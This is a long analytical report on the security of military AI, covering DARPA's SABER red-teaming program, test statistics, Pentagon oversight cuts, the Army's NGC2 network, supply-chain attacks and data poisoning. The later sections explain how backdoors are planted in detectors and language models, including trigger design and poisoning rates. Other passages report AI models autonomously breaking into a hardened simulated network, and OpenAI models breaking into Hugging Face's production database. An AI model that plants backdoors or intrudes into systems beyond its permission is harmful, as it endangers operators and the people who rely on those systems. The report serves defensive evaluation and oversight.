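Bastian's slides define red-team effectiveness as R = 1/(aP + bT + cC). P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a vehicle that slows from 10 metres per second to 6 has a P of 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale. The weights a, b and c add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team, and the goal for the fourth experiment is an R 40 per cent above the baseline.

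The team could reach that goal without finding a more damaging attack. Suppose a is 0.5, b and c are 0.25 each, and in the first experiment P is 0.6 while T and C are both 0.8. The sum in brackets is 0.7, so R is about 1.43. If the team then halves the time and cost but slows the vehicle no more than before, the sum falls to 0.5 and R rises to 2, a gain of 40 per cent. That would be progress, since a quick, cheap attack is more dangerous than a slow, expensive one. But R alone would not show how badly the AI performed, so DARPA would need to report the three components separately. The slides also call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, which is confusing because 1/R falls as attacks become more effective.

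### Contracts and results

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the known contracts date from 2026. In February the agency awarded $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million to BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. A hostile state could spend far more and take longer, so it might manage an attack that SABER's red team could not.

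Lockheed's contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), a page in a government contracts database. If the 24 months began with that contract, the ground-vehicle exercise started in June 2026 and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. The lack of published results is weak evidence of how the attacks went, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA has to approve every publication.

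Measuring the risk first could delay the use of battlefield AI. An army that refused to field any until SABER had finished would wait until 2028, and would then have evidence about only two types of machine. DARPA chose systems that could enter service within one to three years, so some of them may be in use before the final report is published.

### How many clean trials are enough

Showing that failures are rare takes many trials, even when no enemy is interfering. Suppose a vehicle fails in a fraction p of its trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, a tester can work out the largest p for which the run is still plausible. By convention, that means a chance of at least 5 per cent, so the tester solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When n is large, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of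 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Independent trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure, or 473 trials if one of them fails. This confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above 1 per cent would get through 299 trials without a failure less than one time in twenty, which is different from a 95 per cent chance that the system is safe.

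Some systems take much longer to test than others. A computer can run 300 labelled photographs through a target detector in moments, but a team that managed ten cross-country drives a day would need a month for 300. At that pace, a week-long SABER experiment would include 70 drives, and even if none failed, the results would only rule out failure rates above about 4 per cent. Even a 1 per cent failure rate is sometimes too high. At the 1,000 recommendations an hour attributed to Maven, it would mean ten wrong ones every hour.

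The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred frames from one drone flight provide far less evidence than 300 separate trials, since they may show the same launcher in the same light. If all the flights took place in a desert in summer, the bound applies only to those conditions.

### An enemy looks for the worst case

The calculation does not hold when an enemy chooses the conditions. A detector might meet a thousand equally common kinds of scene and fail in only one. In 300 random trials, a tester has a 74 per cent chance of never meeting that scene. The tester would then report a failure rate below 1 per cent, which is correct because the true rate is 0.1 per cent. But an enemy who discovered the scene could recreate it around every launcher, and the detector would fail every time.

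A backdoor is worse, because the attacker can choose a trigger that would almost never occur by chance. Bastian's call for proposals describes a related form of data poisoning, in which the attacker makes a model perform badly in one environment while it still does well on test ranges. More trials on the same ranges would make testers more confident but wouldn't help them find the fault.

A red team deals with this problem by searching for bad cases instead of sampling at random. One success proves that an attack is possible for people with that much access, time and money. The team can then repeat the attack in different weather and on different routes to measure how reliable it is. If a pattern stopped the vehicle in 12 of 40 drives, the estimated success rate would be 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 17 to 47 per cent. Ordinary statistics work here because the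 attack stays the same and only the conditions vary.

A red team's failure to find an attack is much harder to interpret than a success, because the system may be sound or the team may have needed more time. Red-team successes therefore set a minimum for how exposed a system is, while laboratory results give a rough idea of the maximum. The size of the gap between the two is mostly unknown at present.

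### How updates weaken old results

A test result applies to the version of the model that was tested. After retraining, nobody can be sure which of the old results still hold. A small update will probably leave most behaviour unchanged, so 299 clean trials of the previous version are still some evidence about the new one, but they no longer justify the 1 per cent bound. A team that updated a ground vehicle's model every month and wanted to restore the bound each time would have to run ten drives a day indefinitely.

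Hegseth's January memorandum sets a 30-day target for fielding new commercial models, which makes this problem more pressing. The problem is easier to manage for language models, because testers can automatically run thousands of questions on each new version. For machines that move, a realistic compromise is to repeat a few field trials and rerun every attack that has ever succeeded. This would catch an old weakness that had returned but could miss a new one.

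Red-team findings go out of date for the same reason, so Bastian wants SABER to produce an automated tool as well as a report. According to his slides, the tool would take a description of a system and recommend which attacks to try. If it works, retesting after an update should be much cheaper.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In March 2025 DARPA named the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation as one of the intended users of SABER's methods. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in trials. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office.

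His memorandum of 27 May 2025 cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, Military Times reported. Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. Staffing had risen to 45 posts by September 2025. The list of weapons programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Programs left the list because their testing was complete, because the department had cancelled or merged them, or because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

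Before the cuts, the office had about two programs on its list for every civilian post. It now has almost four, with 173 programs and 45 posts. The ratio is only a rough guide to workload, because the posts include administrators and leave out military staff. But in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the staff who assess individual programs also reported having to take on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO identified no fielded weapon in which that had happened.

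These figures cover weapons of every kind, so they are indirect evidence about AI, but some details are more relevant. Staff pointed to gaps in electronic-warfare expertise, one of the four skills SABER is trying to combine. The office closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, but it also created a cyber unit and staffed it faster than most of the rest of the office.

As of February 2026, the office also oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts in the "middle tier of acquisition", a procedure for fielding weapons quickly. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing. Hegseth defended his wider overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But operational testing is one of the main ways to find out what the operational risk is.

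### The withdrawn reports

On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The change became widely known in August. Readers now need a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

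This reason is plausible, but the restriction does little to protect reports that were public for so long. On 17 August, anyone with the direct addresses could still get the files from the same website, and Project On Government Oversight's *POGO Preserves Hidden DOT&E Operational Testing Documents* offers copies of them. The restriction would do more to keep future reports from an enemy, but it would also keep them from everyone else.

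The withdrawal may also be illegal. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited a law that requires the test office to give Congress an unclassified version of its report with no controls on distribution. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, points to another law that requires the Pentagon to make such reports public. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), some critics see the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to reduce oversight. It will make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the Pentagon has tested an AI weapon against attack as well as bad weather.

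### Testing in use

Advocates of speed can answer that a single test before fielding is the wrong model for software that changes every month, and that testing should continue for as long as troops use the system. GAO partly agrees. In December 2025 its auditors criticised the department for leaving out practices that leading technology companies use, including bringing testers in early, testing repeatedly during development and collecting users' feedback throughout (Jamison, 2025, *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies*). The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. According to Warren's letter, the department had carried out none of them by August 2026.

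The main advantage of testing in use is the number of trials. A detector that analysts use 300 times a day could provide enough trials for the rule of three in a day, under real conditions, if someone established the right answer each time. Analysts can instead check a random sample, as long as it includes images in which the software found nothing. A unit can also run a new version alongside the old one for a week and compare their output before anyone relies on the new version.

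This could replace much of the testing now done before fielding, especially for software that predicts repairs or sorts documents, where people can correct an early mistake. It suits distribution shift particularly well, because the tests can change as conditions change during use. Automated checks of the surrounding network, such as the continuous scanning planned for the Army's NGC2 command system, can find known software flaws between formal reviews.

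None of these methods can find an attack that the enemy is saving for a war. A year of good service shows only that the system works when nobody is seriously trying to deceive it. Only a red team can provide evidence about a prepared attack before the war starts, and that evidence is worth having before a system that selects targets is first deployed. Red-teaming need not delay other work, because the team could attack the version about to enter service for a few weeks, then return after major updates while ordinary monitoring continued.

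Testing in use also requires staff, and the Pentagon has few. In October 2026 GAO reviewed "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which includes testing systems and monitoring them in service. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council for sharing solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

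In GAO's survey of ten AI projects, which included target recognition and surveillance tools, three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said its requirements were not aligned with the department's principles, KJZZ reported. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage, so their teams might reasonably not have settled their monitoring plans yet. The survey covered only ten of 378 projects, so it does not establish how common these problems are. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing shortage and give the council a formal charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

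## Can intruders reach the networks military AI runs on?

The most ordinary way to attack military AI requires no knowledge of AI. An intruder who steals a password or exploits a software flaw can change what a model receives, or what an officer sees on a screen, without altering the model. The intruder first has to reach the computers, and militaries usually keep secret how hard that is on their networks. The US Army's newest command system is a partial exception, because a blunt internal assessment of its security leaked to the press in 2025.

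### What NGC2 connects

The Army wants its commanders to run battles using Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a set of software, computers and communications. The systems it replaces each do one job, such as directing artillery, managing logistics or controlling airspace. NGC2 pools their data so that everyone from a soldier to a corps headquarters can run applications and AI on it, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). *5 Major Developments in the Army's Next Generation Command and Control* (Host, 2026) lists four layers: transport, infrastructure, data and applications. The transport layer moves information over satellites, private 5G and ground links, and the data layer lets the applications share it.

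Sharing data between military systems saves time. When a drone reports a vehicle, the same entry can appear on a company commander's tablet and in the software that assigns a gun to it, so nobody has to retype the coordinates. But an intruder who reaches the shared data can affect everything that depends on it.

### The memo of September 2025

Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a contract worth nearly $100 million in July 2025 to build a prototype of NGC2, with partners including Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, signed an internal memo about its security, which the news site Breaking Defense obtained. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli's finding of "critical deficiencies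 in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance".

Chiulli made three complaints, according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. The first was that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, so an intruder could have reached all of it through any user's account. The second was that the platform kept no log of what users did. The third was that it hosted applications from other companies that had not gone through the Army's security assessment. One of them had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws that still needed to be assessed. Many flaws reported by code scans turn out to be harmless or out of an attacker's reach, so these counts overstate the number of ways in.

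The "very high risk" rating makes most sense when the findings are considered together. An intruder could have entered through a badly written application, read everything without facing another barrier, and left no trail. Chiulli therefore warned that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access". Reuters reported no actual break-in, but without logs the Army would have struggled to rule one out.

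### The replies

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir replied that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that had helped sort and reduce the weaknesses.

Palantir's reply does not contradict anything Chiulli wrote, since a secure component can be part of an insecure system. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, later gave a more specific answer, reported in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). He said the company had switched on features that its networking software, Lattice, already had but that the first prototype had not included. If he is right, the fault was much easier to fix than the memo suggests. But his answer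 also confirms that the prototype had run without those features, and switching on access controls does not fix flaws in other companies' code.

The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to Chiulli putting the criticism in a memo. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," he said, arguing that a conversation could have brought the right people together. A conversation is probably faster, but it leaves no record for a later reviewer to check, and outsiders know what needed fixing mainly because of Chiulli's memo.

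### From one application to the commander's map

If an intruder takes over an application that tracks fuel, the possible damage depends on the application's permissions. If it can change anything in the shared data, the intruder could move a friendly unit's symbol by two kilometres or delete the sighting of an enemy launcher. Other applications would show the false picture, perhaps without a commander ever noticing, and an AI tool that recommends targets or routes would give wrong recommendations even though it was working correctly. If the application can only read the data, the intruder can't falsify anything but could copy the position of every unit. Even if the application can do neither, the intruder might send so many requests that the maps stopped updating, though a commander would notice that fairly soon.

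More applications give an intruder more places to start. If, for illustration, each of 40 applications had an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one would be compromised would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. A designer therefore has to assume that some component will be compromised and limit the resulting damage.

Access limits give each user and program only the permissions it needs. The fuel application could then write only fuel levels, so the worst it could do to the data is misstate how much fuel a unit has. Separation divides the network into sections with guarded crossings between them, so an intruder in the logistics section has to break through again to reach the artillery. Logging lets defenders notice odd behaviour and later identify which entries to distrust, though it does not block intruders. Without logs, a commander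 who learns of an intrusion has to either trust all the data or doubt all of it.

Alex Hornberger, who works on cyber security at the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, recommended the first two of these measures at an event in December 2026. He wants agencies to put more effort into limiting the damage from intrusions and less into patching every flaw, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*. Chris Cardran of the software company Splunk said at the event that an AI agent should count as an identity, like a person, because it acts with a user's privileges.

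Cardran's point is a problem for NGC2 because an AI tool that compares data on fuel, positions and sightings needs wide permissions to read all of it. Those permissions would make the tool's account one of the most valuable for an intruder to steal. Tight access limits would make the tool safer but less useful.

### NGC2 in 2026

The Army pressed ahead with Next-Gen C2, planning in May 2026 to equip all 11 of its divisions within five years, at two or three a year (Smith, 2026, *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions*). In June it chose Lattice to connect the data, applications and AI models across the force (DefenseScoop, 2026). The prototype's last trial was a ten-day exercise in July at Fort Irwin, California, with about 10,000 participants and a dedicated opposing force. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division used the system there, called it "functional but not optimized"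 (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*).

By August NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes security measures that, on paper, address many of the concerns in Chiulli's memo. Every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. The Army has turned away vendors that could not meet its requirements. For the past year, Army Cyber Command has also assessed the platform's defences alongside the trials and passed its findings to the developers. Army leaders told reporters that cyber security had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with a first prototype that hosted unassessed applications.

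During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked for the cause. This is the most concrete public evidence that the Army can now see what its software is doing. Axios did not report whether the application was hostile, faulty or just unusual. The answer matters because an enemy who learned how to make a healthy application look suspicious could get it automatically quarantined in the middle of a battle.

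The exercise also showed a trade-off between security and convenience. Troops using an earlier version of the tablet software had to enter long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change this to a single log-in, with further checks running in the background. Soldiers are less likely to evade security rules they find tolerable, but if the enemy captures a tablet whose owner has already logged in, the system relies on the background checks to keep the enemy out.

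All of this comes from the Army, speaking to reporters it had invited. Neither Chiulli's successors nor outside testers have published a second assessment showing which of the original findings still apply. It would be unfair to call NGC2 "very high risk" today based on a memo about an eight-week-old prototype, but it would be just as unwise to call it secure.

### Older networks and weapons

NGC2 is unusual mainly because the public knows so much about it. An earlier Army battlefield network, WIN-T Increment 2, had similar problems. Fortune (2016) reported that the Pentagon's operational test office found in 2015 that the network had improved but still had cyber weaknesses, and warned that these endangered other defence systems connected to it. By then the Army had already commissioned an outside review, which recommended changes to training, hardware and software.

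In 2011, the Air Force found malware at Creech Air Force Base in ground systems that supported Predator and Reaper flights. It described the program as a common one that steals log-in details, and said that the pilots' control of the aircraft had remained secure. Some Chinese authors cite the infection as a cyber attack on American drones, which overstates what happened. The malware was on portable drives that staff used to carry data between systems, so it got in even though the network was kept separate.

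GAO reported in October 2018 that, between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers routinely found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined. A team of two got into one system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some program officials dismissed the results as unrealistic, and one program had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. These weapons were not necessarily AI systems, and the report is eight years old, but an AI model that runs on such a weapon depends on the same passwords.

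Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the US military's cyber defence chief, said in September 2026 that AI had caused a "tenfold" rise in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's networks. Some of the systems had gone nearly 30 years without major upgrades, according to Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. Stanton blamed years of postponed maintenance while the department spent its money on advanced weapons.

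The tenfold figure is hard to interpret because Raw Story gives no starting number, period or definition of a vulnerability. AI finds flaws that were already present in old, unchanged software, and it makes some minor ones worth exploiting because an attacker can now chain them together. The figure may therefore reflect a rise in known or usable weaknesses rather than in their total number. Finding flaws helps defenders fix them, but it increases the danger if an attacker finds them first or the network is too old to repair.

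### When AI does the breaking in

The strongest recent evidence of what AI can do to a well-defended network comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest one without human help.

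The simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has separate sections for corporate, management and research computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and security software on its machines. The designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The models started on one machine with a connection to the network but no log-in details, and had to gain control of the research section. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

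Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with any true success rate above about 78 per cent under the same conditions. The newer model's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. Intruding into a closed network used to take skilled people a long time, which is one objection to Saltini's argument that attacks are cheap. Part of that work may now cost very little, which weakens the objection.

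Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. The testers had disabled the safeguards that stop the models from helping with attacks. No human or AI team was watching the network and responding. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the newest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI compares this to starting inside a network that has already been breached.

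Other conditions may have understated what the models can do. AISI gave them no human guidance, and it called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In a different evaluation, on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

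Zero Energy has no cloud services, which AISI considers unusual for a company today, but an isolated command post might not have them either. Unlike Zero Energy, a classified network should have staff watching it, and an attacker would first have to reach it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The test therefore provides considerable evidence about how far an intruder could get after a first foothold, but little about how the intruder would get one.

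Most intruders still get in through familiar weaknesses. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large British organisations in the year to August 2026 began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. A network with no internet connection is protected from some of these routes, but its valid accounts can still be misused, which is why Chiulli's finding about access was so serious.

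The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC had seen since September also exploited old weaknesses, but they were faster, more persistent and cheaper than earlier attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. These attacks hit civilian organisations. No public evidence shows that an enemy has broken into a military network, with or without AI, and altered the information an AI system gave a commander.

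### Bought-in software and models

An attacker can also get inside a closed network by tampering with something its owner installs. Most organisations start from an AI model that someone else has trained and run it with free software libraries, which in turn depend on hundreds of smaller packages. Anyone who tampers with one of these before it is distributed can reach every organisation that downloads it, including those whose networks never connect to the internet.

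Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. The models exploited a common file format that can carry program instructions as well as a model's numbers, so opening the file could run the attacker's code. People were still finding such files there a year later. Safer practices exist, but Smith and Ingram think developers care more about performance than security.

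In late 2022, PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building AI, relied on a package called torchtriton that its makers kept in their own store. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the general public store, and the standard installation tool preferred the public version. Developers who installed a test release of PyTorch got the malicious one, which collected user names, system details and files from their computers. A password or firewall would not have stopped them from installing it.

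Updating a library does not always remove an old danger either. Keras, another AI library, added a mode that blocks hidden code in model files, but for compatibility it still loaded files in an older format without that protection. An attacker could get around the block by supplying a file in the older format.

Public sites that host AI models are also targets. OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face and reached its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The article reports no change to the models stored there, but an intruder with the right access to such a site could replace a popular model for thousands of users at once.

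Buyers can check a file's digital signature, open it first on an isolated computer, and scan it for known malicious code. A signature proves that the file is the one its publisher released, but if an attacker got into the publisher's systems before the release, the file will carry both a valid signature and the malicious code. Isolated testing helps more with code that acts immediately than with code that waits. None of these checks will reveal whether someone corrupted the model's training data.

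NGC2 has over 60 vendors, each with its own suppliers. The Army plans to keep adding and dropping vendors as the market changes, which helps it avoid depending on a weak product but makes the suppliers harder to track. Reviews before installation are the main barrier to intrusion through suppliers, so which reviews Hegseth's board waives matters a good deal.

### Whether AI helps defenders as much

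The same AI models can search software for flaws to exploit or to repair. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment based partly on a meeting of experts, finds that AI has strengthened both attackers and defenders. Attackers use it to write convincing phishing messages, and increasingly to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In February 2026 one unskilled attacker used commercial AI services and passwords stolen in earlier incidents to break into several devices. Defenders use AI to search source code for flaws, analyse network traffic and sort through more records than people could read.

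GAO does not say whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall. Its experts pointed out that there are no widely accepted criteria for measuring what generative AI can do in attack or defence, so any claim that it favours one side is, for now, a matter of judgement. They also warned that AI security tools can themselves become targets.

Two British pilot schemes used advanced models to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, ITPro reported. In a two-week trial, AISI had models search a working copy of its own research platform, then fixed several real faults they found. Defenders start with an advantage because they can give the model their source code and network plans, even before the software goes into use.

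An attacker only has to find a flaw, while the defender also has to write a repair, test it and install it everywhere. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, not days. A unit in the field with an intermittent radio link may not be able to do that, and neither may an office that needs new security approval for each change. Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on how quickly the defenders can update. By that reasoning, a new platform with continuous scanning, such as NGC2, could end up safer than the 30-year-old networks Stanton described, even though it has far more software to attack. It would still have to exchange data with some of those older networks.

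The balance may also shift soon. Help Net Security reported that Haigh expects openly available models to match the two Astra models' cyber skills during 2027. Users of those open models could remove any safeguards and run them without a company watching.

### Tests that would settle the question

The simplest step would be to repeat Chiulli's assessment. An independent team could retest each finding from September 2025 on the version that I Corps headquarters is due to receive and report how many remain open. The Army could publish the totals without describing any flaw.

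Letting a red team attack an NGC2 unit during an exercise would be more informative. The team would attack from several starting points: outside the network, with a captured tablet, and in control of one vendor's application. For each, it would record how often it could read, alter or block what the commander saw, how long that took, and how long the defenders took to notice. If the team rarely got in from outside but could usually alter the map from a single application, the Army would know to focus on internal barriers. The test should include defenders on duty and at least one team that uses the latest AI models. Hornberger warns that scheduled red-team exercises can turn into compliance drills, so some attacks should be unannounced.

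AISI is already planning part of this for civilian networks. Its next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing the success rates from the two positions would show how much protection a network's outer defences still give. An army needs to know this before it relies on a closed network to protect its AI.

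## Can poisoned data corrupt a military model?

A closed network protects the computers a model runs on, but much of the model's training data may have come from outside. An attacker who poisons that data can change the model before it reaches the network.

### How a backdoor forms

Suppose engineers train a target detector on 10,000 labelled photographs, 1,000 of which show missile launchers. An enemy adds 100 more photographs of launchers, each with an orange square on the roof and the label "bus". Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on all 10,100 images. Labelling every launcher a bus would produce 1,000 errors, while labelling none of them a bus would produce 100. The model can get both groups right only by treating the orange square as a sign of a bus. It then still recognises ordinary launchers, but the enemy can hide one by painting an orange square on its roof.

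In mathematical terms, training searches for the list of numbers θ that makes the total loss, a measure of error, as small as possible:

L(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(f(zⱼ; θ), t)

Here f(x; θ) is the model's output for an image x, and ℓ grows as that output gets further from the label. The first sum covers the clean images xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ. The second covers the poisoned images zⱼ, which all carry the attacker's label t. The engineers see a single collection of images and don't know that their total combines two sums. A large model has enough adjustable numbers to make both sums small, so it can learn the backdoor while losing little accuracy on clean images.

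An ordinary test uses new clean images, so it estimates only the model's error rate on clean images. A backdoored model and an unpoisoned one could each label 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, even if the backdoored model mislabels nearly every image containing an orange square. If one photograph in 100,000 happened to contain such a square, the test would have about a 1 per cent chance of including one. If it did, the testers would probably take the resulting mistake for one of the 50 ordinary errors.

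The trigger can also be something that occurs only in war. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, gives as examples a pattern on enemy vehicles and a type of radio interference found only in conflict. An enemy who relies on such a trigger risks the army replacing or retraining the model before a war starts.

### The 250-document study

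The amount of data an attacker must corrupt depends on the model and the behaviour the attacker wants to cause. Researchers used to assume that poisoning a language model required a fixed share of its training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

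The researchers tried to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random word fragments. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean text somewhat and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

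The researchers measured how much the trigger increased the perplexity, or unpredictability, of a model's writing, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

So an attacker may not need more documents to poison a larger model, and almost anyone could write 250. But these documents only made the models produce gibberish, which any reader would notice at once. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues made one model switch from English to German, and trained others to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Making a model quietly misreport where an enemy brigade is would be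 harder, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

A study found that 250 poisoned documents can put a backdoor into language models with up to 13 billion parameters. It didn't test larger models, so it doesn't support the claim in the trade publication ExecutiveGov that this works on a model "of any size". The study also didn't put the models through the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training might weaken a backdoor, but earlier research on whether backdoors survive it was inconclusive.

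### Poisoned pictures of military vehicles

The closest public experiment to a military case comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 public photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and used the images to train two versions of YOLO, a widely used object detector already trained on other images. They then tried BadDet, a known attack that adds a visible patch to some training images and relabels the objects in them, in this case always as "military truck". An attack counted as successful if the trained detector gave that label to an object in a patched test image.

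Liezenga and colleagues tried nine patch sizes, so the results are ranges. The score on clean images is an F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms and would be 100 for a perfect detector.

| Share of training images poisoned | Detector | Attack success | Score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | YOLOv3 | – | 94.2 |
| 0% | YOLOv10 | – | 94.9 |
| 20% | YOLOv10 | 5–10% | 88–92 |
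| 30% | YOLOv3 | 17–29% | 77–86 |
| 30% | YOLOv10 | 17–39% | 80–86 |
| 40% | YOLOv3 | 35–52% | 62–75 |
| 40% | YOLOv10 | 37–50% | 65–77 |

This attack is poor because the enemy has to corrupt a third of the collection to succeed even a quarter of the time, and by then the detector does so badly on clean images that an ordinary test would expose the problem. The detectors also labelled unpatched objects as military trucks about as often as patched ones, and sometimes more often. They seem to have learned mainly from the wrong labels rather than the patch, in which case the attack hardly produced a backdoor. BadDet had worked better in its original tests on civilian photographs, where poisoning 30 per cent of the images gave success rates of 48.5 and 75.7 per cent on two standard collections.

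The poisoned shares of 30 per cent and 0.00016 per cent represent fairly similar numbers of examples, at most 437 of 1,456 images in the first case and 250 documents in the second. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share for detectors too, a much larger military collection might need no more poisoned images than this small one. Nobody has published a test of this. Liezenga and colleagues also warn that subtler attacks already work on simpler models that give each image a single label. Some of those attacks leave every label correct, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. If adapted to detectors, they would be much more dangerous than BadDet.

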